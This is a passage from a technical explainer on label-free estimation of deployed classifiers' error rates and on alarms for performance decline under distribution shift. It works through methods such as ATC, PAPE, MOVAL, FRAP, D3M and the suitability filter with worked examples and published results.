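The estimate is reliable only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Even with perfect calibration, chance affects a small sample. If three independent answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, the probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. Using thousands of cases makes this random variation small but doesn't remove errors caused by poor calibration.

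### When confidence stays high and accuracy falls

Suppose the invented pedestrian detector has an average confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 99% on day images, but an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of only 92% on night images. On the test set, where a tenth of the images were taken at night, the average confidence is 98.8% and the accuracy is 98.3%, so the detector looks well calibrated. When half of driving happens at night, the average confidence falls only to 98%. The operator would estimate an error rate of 2% and conclude that the claim of "below 3%" still holds, although the true rate is 4.5%.

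A simple correction, called *difference of confidence*, subtracts the gap measured on the reference data. That gap is half a percentage point, so the estimated error rate rises to 2.5%, which is still too low. The gap at night is five points, but the test set contained too few night images to affect the average noticeably.

Engineers also use *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. Engineers choose the constant using the reference data, so it may not suit the new inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* reports that, on artificially corrupted photographs, accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by 24.6 percentage points without temperature scaling and by 8.5 points with it. On satellite images, the error fell from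 33.5 to 12.8 points.

Average confidence can still work well when the model stays calibrated after the shift. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more complex methods on synthetic data under covariate shift. For binary classifiers, average confidence beat the other methods in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

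### Counting the cases below a threshold

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) uses the order of the confidence values and ignores their exact size. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 labelled reference cases and count its errors. Suppose there are 100, or 10%.
2. Sort these cases by confidence and set a threshold so that 100 of them fall below it. Suppose the threshold is 72%.
3. Run the model on operational cases and count those with a confidence below 72%. If 18% of them fall below it, the estimated error rate is 18%.

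Writing $s(x)$ for the confidence and $t$ for the threshold, the method chooses $t$ so that

$$P_{\text{ref}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = \text{reference error}, \qquad \text{and estimates} \qquad \text{current error} = P_{\text{now}}\big(s(x) < t\big).$$

The confidence can be the highest probability or a measure based on *entropy*, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other answers.

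The method matches only the totals, so the 100 reference cases below the threshold need not be the 100 that the model got wrong. It therefore tolerates a model that is too confident everywhere, because the threshold is then higher. But the estimate depends on which cases fall below the threshold. The pedestrian detector made 17 errors on its 1,000 test images. If nine of the 17 least confident images were taken by day and eight at night, the method correctly estimates an error rate of 4.5% when half of driving happens at night. If low confidence is equally common by day and at night, the estimate stays at 1.7%.

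Garg and colleagues tested the method in 2022 and reported that its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of their tests, all after temperature scaling. The last column uses the entropy measure. The "two models" column uses the disagreement between two separately trained models, a method explained below.

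| Test data | Average confidence | Two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected or drawn differently | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The gain varies widely between rows. In the last two, the models had to sort new subtypes into familiar categories, as when a model trained on some dog breeds has to recognise another breed as a dog. ATC was still the most accurate method there, but its estimates were wrong by 11 to 18 points, which is too inaccurate to support a safety claim.

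Garg and colleagues also studied an artificial task with two features, one that determines the answer and one that is only correlated with it. They proved that the method estimates accuracy correctly when only the strength of that correlation changes. If the values of the first feature instead move closer to the boundary between the two answers, the method can overestimate accuracy. An operator who sees only the confidence values cannot tell which change has occurred.

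### From probabilities to missed positives

Many safety claims concern missed positives, and overall accuracy can hide them. Calibrated probabilities can provide this figure too. Suppose that, besides the three patients above, the model classifies two as negative and gives them probabilities of disease of 30% and 10%. The expected numbers are then:

| | Classified positive | Classified negative |
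|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Truly negative | 0.7 | 1.6 |

We expect 2.7 of the five patients to have the disease and the model to miss 0.4 of them, a miss rate of about 15%. *Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) does this calculation after using the reference data to correct the model's probabilities. If 70% of reference patients with a score of 0.8 had the disease, CBPE replaces every score of 0.8 with 0.7.

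This correction can become outdated even if the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. Suppose that 300 reference patients received a score of 0.8. Of these, 200 were under 60, and 180 of them (90%) had the disease. The other 100 were older, and 60 of them (60%) had it. The score therefore matched the 80% of all 300 patients who had the disease. If two-thirds of current patients with this score are in the older group, only 70% of patients with this score would have the disease.

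#### Recalibrating for the current mix

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It uses the density ratios from the previous section as weights when working out what each score means:

$$c(s) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, f(x_i)=s} w(x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i:\, f(x_i)=s} w(x_i)}.$$

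The sums run over the reference cases with score $s$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 otherwise. In the example, younger patients have gone from two-thirds to one-third of those with a score of 0.8, so each has a weight of 0.5. Older patients have a weight of 2. The corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 180 + 2 \times 60}{0.5 \times 200 + 2 \times 100} = \frac{210}{300} = 70\%.$$

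In practice, few cases share exactly the same score, so PAPE fits a regression model that estimates $c(s)$ from cases with similar scores.

The last step applies the corrected probabilities to the $n$ operational cases. Write $\hat y_i$ for the model's answer and $m(\hat y, y)$ for the value of the performance measure when the correct answer is $y$. Then

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c(s_i)\,m(\hat y_i,1) + \big(1-c(s_i)\big)\,m(\hat y_i,0)\Big].$$

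For accuracy, $m$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so each positive output adds $c(s_i)$ and each negative output adds $1 - c(s_i)$. For the F1 score or the miss rate, the operator first estimates the four numbers in the table of expected outcomes.

PAPE uses the same weights as importance weighting but depends less on a few heavily weighted cases. It counts how often each score occurs in the operational data and uses the weights only to estimate how often patients with that score have the predicted outcome. If that rate is the same for every kind of patient who receives the score, errors in the weights have little effect on the estimate.

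#### How calibration error limits the estimate

Suppose that the true probability for score $s$ is $c(s) + \epsilon_s$. The error in the estimate is then

$$m - \hat m = \sum_s P(s)\,\epsilon_s\,\big[m(\hat y_s,1) - m(\hat y_s,0)\big],$$

where $P(s)$ is how often the score occurs in operation and $\hat y_s$ is the model's answer at that score. For accuracy, the bracket is 1 for a positive answer and −1 for a negative one, which gives the limit

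$$|m - \hat m| \le \sum_s P(s)\,|\epsilon_s|.$$

If the corrected probabilities are wrong by three percentage points on average, the estimated accuracy is wrong by at most three points. The actual error is often smaller because some errors cancel out. For example, if all the probabilities are too high, the estimate is too optimistic about positive answers and too pessimistic about negative ones. Errors don't cancel in this way for the miss rate, because probabilities that are too low reduce the estimated number of missed patients. The operator also can't calculate the limit on the accuracy error without new labels, because it depends on the calibration error in current operation.

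#### Tests on census data

Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in detail in a preprint of the same paper. They used American census data from 2015 to 2018 for five tasks, such as predicting a person's income group or employment, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of classifier on the 2015 data, used the 2016 data as the reference, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. After removing small datasets and models no better than chance, they had 959 combinations of dataset and model. They divided the later data into 36,675 batches of 2,000 people and compared each estimate with the performance calculated from the labels.

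The table gives the average error, measured in standard errors. One standard error is the typical chance variation in performance between batches of 2,000 people. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change since the test | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
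| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence-based estimation | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error in estimating accuracy, F1 score and AUROC. Its lead over importance weighting is small for accuracy, but there was little room for improvement, because chance variation between batches would give even a perfect estimate of expected accuracy an error of about 0.8. The advantage is clearer in a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, where PAPE scored 1.28 for accuracy, importance weighting 1.40 and confidence-based estimation 1.75. Average thresholded confidence was hardly better than assuming no change, and for the F1 score and AUROC it was worse. It was designed for accuracy, so the comparison on the other two measures is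 not entirely fair.

The changes in these data occurred naturally over one or two years. This makes the test more realistic than one with artificial shifts, but it also means that many of the changes were mild. A hospital that opens a clinic in another country could face a much larger shift, and these results provide little evidence of how PAPE would perform there.

Three of the preprint's four authors, Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis, worked at NannyML, a venture-backed company that makes open-source software for monitoring deployed models. The company developed confidence-based estimation, and two of Kivimäki's co-authors on the study of average confidence worked there. NannyML benefits if such methods appear to work well, and its researchers chose the tests and implemented the competing methods.

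PAPE can fail under concept shift or label shift, or when operational inputs have no counterpart in the reference data. In the earlier example with low and high readings, it would estimate an error rate of 24% even if label shift had made the true rate 16%. The method is for classifiers with two possible answers, and the preprint gives no uncertainty intervals for its estimates. In an extra test on Californian employment data, all the methods were less accurate with smaller batches, and the accuracy of importance weighting fell most.

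### Correcting the confidence for each answer separately

Applying a single confidence correction to all answers can hide large errors in the rarer ones. For example, an invented skin-lesion model has an average confidence of 97% for both of its possible answers. On the reference data, 98% of its 900 "benign" answers and 60% of its 100 "malignant" answers are correct, so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. Subtracting 2.8 percentage points from every confidence value makes the average confidence match that accuracy. If half of the model's answers in a new clinic are "malignant" and each type of answer is correct as often as before, its accuracy falls to 79%, but its average corrected confidence stays at 94.2%.

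A separate correction for each answer would give the right figure. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, do this in MOVAL, a tool intended mainly for medical images from a new scanner or hospital. They give each answer its own temperature, subtraction or confidence threshold, chosen so that the estimated and measured performance for that answer match on the reference data. MOVAL then averages the corrected probabilities from three such methods.

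The tool also covers *segmentation*, in which a model outlines a structure by classifying every pixel. The Dice coefficient from the section on available labels normally requires an expert's outline. MOVAL replaces that outline with the model's corrected probabilities:

$$\widehat{\text{Dice}} = \frac{2\sum_{i \in A} \hat p_i}{|A| + \sum_i \hat p_i},$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels inside the model's outline and $\hat p_i$ is the corrected probability that pixel $i$ belongs to the structure. If an outline contains four pixels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the pixels outside it have a total probability of 0.5, the estimate is 6/7.5, or 0.8.

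Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested MOVAL on skin lesions, two collections of everyday photographs, and MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain. For the skin lesions, they trained and calibrated the model on one collection and tested it on seven others from different institutions. For the scans, they used both real changes of scanner or hospital and artificial ones such as added noise. The table shows the average error in percentage points. F1 and Dice are the same measure when applied to pixels.

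| What they estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| F1 score, classification | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity, classification | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Dice, heart scans | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Dice, prostate and brain scans | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The estimates of overall accuracy and of the heart outlines are close enough to be useful. The sensitivity estimate is far less reliable. Its average error is nearly 16 points, so a hospital could not use it to check a claim that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of malignant lesions. For the heart scans, MOVAL's sensitivity estimates were no better than those of the best earlier method, although both were wrong by only about three points.

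Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and performance measures, a choice an operator would have to make without labels from the new hospital. They also advise users to check that the labelling rules and the patient population have not changed. If the shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness, they recommend checking the calibration on a small labelled sample.

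### Comparing the answers of two models

An operator can also train a second model and estimate the error rate as the share of cases on which it disagrees with the deployed one. Both models usually have the same design and training data but start from different random values.

Disagreement does not generally equal the error rate. Suppose there are two possible answers, each model has an error rate of $e$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the cases. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so

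$$\text{disagreement} = 2(e - b).$$

This equals $e$ only if the models share exactly half of their errors ($b = e/2$). If they share more than half, the method underestimates the error rate.

In the day and night example, suppose that two pedestrian detectors each err on 1% of day images and share half of these errors. They then disagree on 1% of day images, which equals each detector's error rate, as the method requires. At night each errs on 8% of images, but both usually miss the same people in dark clothing, so they err together on 7% of images and disagree on 2%. If half of driving happens at night, their overall disagreement rate is 1.5%, one-third of each detector's true error rate of 4.5%.

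*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why shared errors are likely. Two detectors with the same design, training data and training procedure may respond to unfamiliar conditions in the same way. If both give the same wrong answer, comparing them does not reveal the error. Rosenfeld and Garg reduce this problem by training a critic to disagree with the model being evaluated. Disagreement can also serve as an alarm without being converted to an error rate.

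#### A foundation model as the second opinion

A second model trained on different data should share fewer of the first model's errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP or SigLIP as the second model. Both are *foundation models* trained on large collections of images with text. They can score how well each class name in a list fits an image, so they need no training for the task.

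Their method, FRAP, does not treat the foundation model's answer as the truth. CLIP's raw scores for different class names are so similar that converting them directly gives every class nearly the same probability. FRAP therefore rescales them to match the deployed model's probabilities as closely as possible. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities and gives more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. The score for an image is

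$$\sum_j p_j\, q_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the deployed model's probability for class $j$ and $q_j$ is the mixed probability. Suppose the deployed model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. If CLIP gives "cat" 80%, the score is 0.78. If CLIP gives "dog" 80% instead, the score falls to 0.56. FRAP finally sets a threshold on the reference data, as average thresholded confidence does, and counts the operational images below it.

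Li, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 18 combinations of image collection and shift, using models saved at different stages of training. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two similar models | 14.9 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| CLIP's answers treated as correct | 10.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
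| FRAP with random probabilities in place of CLIP | 8.1 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| Best earlier method | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, but only by 0.2 points, and it was the best method on six of the 18 combinations. Replacing CLIP's output with random probabilities increased the average error by only 1.6 points and still gave slightly better estimates than average thresholded confidence, which suggests that CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of FRAP's accuracy.

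How much the foundation model helped depended strongly on the images. On differently collected photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday categories, FRAP with CLIP was off by 2.1 points and average thresholded confidence by about 12. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by 2.0. SigLIP did best with a fixed scaling, which gave an average error of 5.7 points, compared with 7.3 for FRAP's automatic scaling. Li, Zhao and colleagues leave open how an operator should choose the foundation model. Without labels, an operator would struggle to tell whether a given model works well on an unusual kind of image, such as a scan from a specialised medical device.

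### When a model gives nearly everyone the same answer

A model can be highly confident and still give almost every input the same answer. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with *dispersity*, the spread of a model's answers over the possible classes. Their preferred measure is the *nuclear norm* of the table $P$ that holds the model's probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which they divide by a constant so that the highest possible score is 1:

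$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $k$ the number of classes. If a model assigns four inputs to one of two classes with complete confidence, the score is 0.71. If it assigns two inputs to each class, again with complete confidence, the score is 1. Average confidence is 100% in both cases.

Deng and colleagues report that measures combining confidence and dispersity generally follow accuracy more closely than measures of confidence alone. The operator needs other labelled data to convert these combined measures into an error rate. They can also become less reliable when some classes are much more common than others, because even a correct model then has low dispersity. For example, a correct model for a rare disease should give nearly everyone the same answer.

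#### The radar study

Zang and colleagues use the expected share of each answer to estimate the error rate directly. Their radar detector classifies each echo as a target or as *clutter*, an unwanted echo from the sea. They use optimal transport to find the smallest total change that would make the detector's probabilities match the proportions of targets and clutter in the reference data.

Suppose that four out of ten reference echoes came from targets. In rough seas, the detector classifies nine of ten echoes as clutter and one as a target, each with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an error rate of 5%. Optimal transport must instead assign the label "target" to four echoes. The one that the detector called a target costs 0.05, the probability that the detector gave to clutter. Three of the others must also become targets, at a cost of 0.95 each, and the remaining six cost 0.05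 each. The estimated error rate is

$$\frac{0.05 + 3 \times 0.95 + 6 \times 0.05}{10} = 32\%.$$

If four of the ten echoes came from targets, the detector missed at least three, so the true error rate is at least 30%. A variant counts the echoes whose cost is above a threshold, which reduces the effect of a few extreme values.

They tested both versions on 71 hourly recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over about three days in varying sea states. The targets were two buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object added to the recordings. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each one's error rate on the other 70. They grouped the recordings by the detector's true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so that the many easy recordings wouldn't dominate the result. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

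| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence, highest-probability version | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Much of this large improvement came from recordings on which the detectors performed badly. The confidence-based methods greatly underestimated the error rate on those recordings, where an operator most needs a warning.

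The result depends on the proportions of targets and clutter staying roughly the same. Zang and colleagues state this assumption, which is more plausible for a fixed radar watching the same buoys than for most deployed models. If only one of the ten echoes in the example had come from a target, the detector could have been right every time, and optimal transport would still have estimated an error rate of 32%. The basic version never gives a lower error rate than average confidence does, so it cannot correct an average-confidence estimate that is already too high.

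A closely related method did less well on the images that Li, Zhao and colleagues tested. Its estimates were off by 7.7 points on average, compared with 12.3 for average confidence. On satellite images, they were off by 8.0 points, compared with only 4.0 for average confidence. One possible reason is that the proportions of different land uses had changed, but the tests did not establish this.

### What each method needs

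| Method | What the operator needs | Shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Probabilities that are calibrated on current inputs | Any shift that makes the model overconfident |
| Average thresholded confidence | Confidence values and labelled reference data | More errors without more low-confidence answers, as can happen with new subtypes |
| Confidence-based estimation | Scores and labelled reference data | A different mix of inputs behind the same score |
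| PAPE | The same, plus reference and operational inputs for the density ratios | Label shift, concept shift, or inputs missing from the reference data |
| MOVAL | The model's raw scores and labelled reference cases for each answer | New labelling rules or a different patient population |
| Two similar models | A second trained model | Conditions in which both make the same mistakes |
| FRAP | A suitable foundation model, class names and labelled reference data | Images that the foundation model also misjudges |
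| Optimal transport | The model's probabilities and the reference share of each answer | A change in how often each answer occurs |

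## Raising an alarm when performance has probably fallen

An operator may only need to know whether a model's error rate has risen above a limit, such as the 3% in the pedestrian detector's safety claim, rather than the exact rate. An alarm is a rule for deciding whether it has. It can use a crude measure of performance, as long as the measure reliably gets worse when the model makes more mistakes. A *false alarm* occurs when the alarm goes off even though performance is acceptable. An alarm can also miss a real decline, and the share of real declines it detects is its *power*.

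### Why a change in the inputs is a poor safety alarm

Many monitoring tools use *drift tests*, which compare current inputs with reference inputs and raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance. These tests need no labels, but the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that the changes they detect do not always affect performance.

In the day and night example, suppose the share of night images falls from 10% to 2%. The detector's error rate improves from 1.7% to 1.1%, but a drift test with enough images still raises an alarm. With many images, even trivial changes trigger the test. If the night share rises from 10% to 11%, the error rate rises by only 0.07 percentage points, but a comparison of two months with 100,000 images each would almost certainly detect the change.

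It is also hard to guess which visible changes matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) gave altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten percentage points. The alterations included motion blur, a zigzag line across the image and a change in the digit's position. Only the change in position consistently raised the error rate that much, although to people it looks like the mildest of the three.

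Drift tests can also miss small changes that do harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, ran five drift tests on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to match the standard CIFAR-10 collection closely. Many models do slightly worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. With batches of 50 photographs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the tests detected the change in only 4% to 12% of batches, which is about as often as they would have raised an alarm if nothing had changed.

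### The cost of testing every week

A 5% false-alarm rate is low for a test that an operator runs once. If the operator runs it every week on new data and performance never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

The operator should expect two or three false alarms a year. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test, though more slowly if the operator tests all the data collected so far instead of each week's data separately, because successive results are then more alike. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate soon exceeded that rate when they repeated it as data arrived.

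The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real declines harder to detect. A decline of three standard errors would trigger the uncorrected test 91% of the time and the corrected one only 46% of the time. If the operator doesn't know how many tests there will be, each later test must get a smaller share. In one such scheme, the 52nd test is allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.001%.

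A *confidence sequence* loses less power because it takes into account that successive checks share most of their data. It is a bound that the operator can update after every case. For a lower bound $L_t$ on an error rate $R$,

$$P(L_t > R \text{ at any time } t) \le \delta,$$

so the chance that the bound is ever wrong is at most $\delta$, however often the operator checks it.

### The suitability filter: clearing a model instead of raising an alarm

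An ordinary alarm assumes that performance is acceptable until the data suggest otherwise. The *suitability filter* starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than a permitted margin $m$, and clears the model only if the data are strong enough to reject this. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, describe the following steps:

1. Run the model on labelled reference cases set aside for this purpose. Record 12 signals for each output, such as the highest probability and the gap between the two highest raw scores.
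2. Train a simple classifier to predict from these signals whether the model's answer is correct.
3. Apply this classifier to the test set and to the operational data, and average the predicted probabilities of a correct answer in each.
4. Test whether the operational average $\hat\mu_{\text{now}}$ is less than $m$ below the reference average $\hat\mu_{\text{ref}}$.

The test in step 4 uses

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_{\text{now}} + m - \hat\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{now}}^2/n_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{ref}}^2/n_{\text{ref}}}},$$

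where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities and $n$ the number of cases. In large samples, a value above 1.645 gives the verdict "suitable" at the 5% level. Any lower value gives "inconclusive".

Suppose the average is 90% on 2,000 test cases and 88.5% on 1,000 operational cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each set and a margin of three points. Then $t$ is 1.94 and the model passes. With an operational average of 88%, $t$ is 1.29 and the verdict is "inconclusive", even though the estimated drop of two points is within the margin.

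The 5% limits the chance of clearing a model that has become worse by more than the margin. It doesn't limit false alarms, so an operator who treats every "inconclusive" as an alarm may get many of them. Repeated testing also makes a wrong pass more likely. If a model is just outside the margin and the operator tests it on new data every week, it has about a 93% chance of passing at least once in a year. Pouget and colleagues suggest corrections for repeated tests, including some from clinical trials.

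The guarantee requires the predicted probabilities of a correct answer to be calibrated on the operational data, which is the same difficulty that affects confidence-based estimates. If the operator can label a small current sample, the margin can be corrected:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_{\text{now}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted accuracy minus the measured accuracy. In the example, suppose that the model's accuracy on the test set really is 90%, but its accuracy in operation is 86.5% instead of the predicted 88.5%. The true drop of 3.5 points exceeds the margin, so the filter was wrong to clear the model. The corrected margin is one point, $t$ falls to −0.65, and the verdict changes to "inconclusive". However, an accuracy measured on 200 labelled cases would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the correction itself.

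Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images of buildings and land use, all with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, the model's accuracy had fallen by more than three points, and the filter never cleared the model. This is a good result, but the experiments reused 46 sets of images, some of them overlapping, and three trained models, so they are much less varied than 29,000 experiments on separate data and models would be. The filter often overestimated accuracy on the new images. This did little harm with a margin of zero, because large overestimates mostly occurred when the true drop was even larger. In a test with a margin of five points, poor calibration led to more wrong clearances.

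The filter's reliability also depends on which signals it uses. When it used only the spread of the model's raw scores, it wrongly cleared 17% of the degraded cases on images from the original period, but 81% on images from later years. An operator without new labels could not have seen this difference. Pouget and colleagues limit the filter to average accuracy under covariate shift and say it does not address safety-critical uses where each individual case matters.

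### D3M: unusual disagreement on current inputs

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), would ideally train a critic like Rosenfeld and Garg's for each batch of inputs and record how often it disagrees with the deployed model. D3M replaces this expensive search with random sampling:

1. Train the model with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score.
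2. Draw a batch of $m$ reference inputs and use these ranges to generate 5,000 alternative sets of answers. Record the largest disagreement between any of these sets and the model's own answers. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. Do the same for a batch of $m$ operational inputs. Raise an alarm if its largest disagreement is among the top 5% of the reference values, or whatever share the operator has chosen as the false-alarm rate.

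With $\bar y_i$ for the model's own answer to input $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ for the answer in alternative set $k$, the largest disagreement is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\big].$$

Suppose the largest disagreement is below 15% in 950 of the 1,000 reference batches. The alarm then goes off for a batch of 200 inputs when any alternative set changes at least 30 answers. The device does not need the training data or any current labels.

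Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the ideal version has a false-alarm rate close to the chosen rate when the shift is harmless, and that it detects harmful shifts if the batches are large enough. They assume covariate shift for both results and define a harmful shift by disagreement, which matches a real loss of accuracy only under further conditions.

Larger batches do not help if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed one as much on the reference data as on the operational data. The test's power is then no better than roughly the false-alarm rate. This is less likely if the deployed model is accurate on the reference data.

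The table shows how often several methods detected a known decline from batches of 50 inputs, with false alarms allowed at a rate of 10%. The heart records and tissue slides came from hospitals that were not in the reference data. Detectron is an earlier method that trains new disagreeing classifiers for each batch.

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
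| Classifier that separates old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

D3M detected at least 99% of the declines in all three datasets when it had 200 inputs, but with ten inputs it detected only 38% for the heart records and 40% for the photographs. These figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that detected these same shifts best. They also repeated the test until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%. An operator can check the false-alarm rate on reference data but cannot tune the settings on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

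They also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on admissions from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods until the end of 2021. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance clearly fell, and every method detected the drop. The first test is better evidence for D3M, because a simple drift test would also have detected such an extreme change in age.

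### Tracking errors over time, with and without labels

D3M's false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a weekly check has the problem described above. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid it with a confidence sequence, but their method needs at least some true labels, which may arrive late. They calculate an upper bound $U$ on the reference error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

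$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rise that the operator tolerates. Suppose that the reference error rate is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is five points. The alarm then goes off once the lower bound passes 17.5%. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, provided that the labelled cases are representative.

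Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing errors with predictions from a second model. Amoukou also led the later work on weighting test cases by bins. Individual errors are hard to predict, and in their tests on tabular data the second model explained less than 30% of the variation. They therefore use it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest:

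1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error from the input.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cut-off for the predicted error and flag every case above it. Choose it, together with a definition of a "large" error, so that the flags catch as many large errors as possible while at most 20% of them are wrong.
3. In operation, count the share of flagged cases. Raise an alarm if it has risen by more than the tolerance and an allowance for uncertainty.

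Amoukou and colleagues derive two versions of the test. In the more powerful one, the algebra simplifies to

$$F_t - F_{\text{ref}} > \varepsilon + w_t + 2w_{\text{ref}},$$

where $F_t$ is the share of cases flagged since monitoring began, $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the share flagged in the reference data, and the $w$ terms allow for uncertainty. If the flagged share rises from 12% to 17%, the tolerance is one point and both $w$ terms are one point, the rise of five points exceeds the required four and the alarm goes off. In effect, this is a drift test on a single quantity, chosen because it is related to the model's errors.

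The limit on false alarms applies to the whole monitoring period, provided that the share of cases flagged despite having small errors does not rise above its level in the reference data. The operator cannot check this assumption without labels. In the example, suppose that 10% of reference cases were flagged correctly and 2% wrongly. If unusual but easy inputs raise the wrong flags to 7%, the alarm goes off although the model makes no more large errors than before. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested, but the violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

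Amoukou and colleagues compared this method with one that tracks the average predicted error. On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On American census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, 2% of their method's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of harmful shifts. Tracking the average detected 1%. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been slight.

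Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health survey data. With 3,000 current cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. They explain Detectron's false alarms with an example in which the inputs move to a region where the deployed model is still always right. Another classifier can fit the old data equally well but disagree with the deployed model in the new region, so Detectron raises an alarm about a harmless change. However, Detectron also raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 tests in which nothing had changed. The example does not explain those alarms, so the set-up of the comparison may be partly responsible.

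### Setting the limit, the margin and the window

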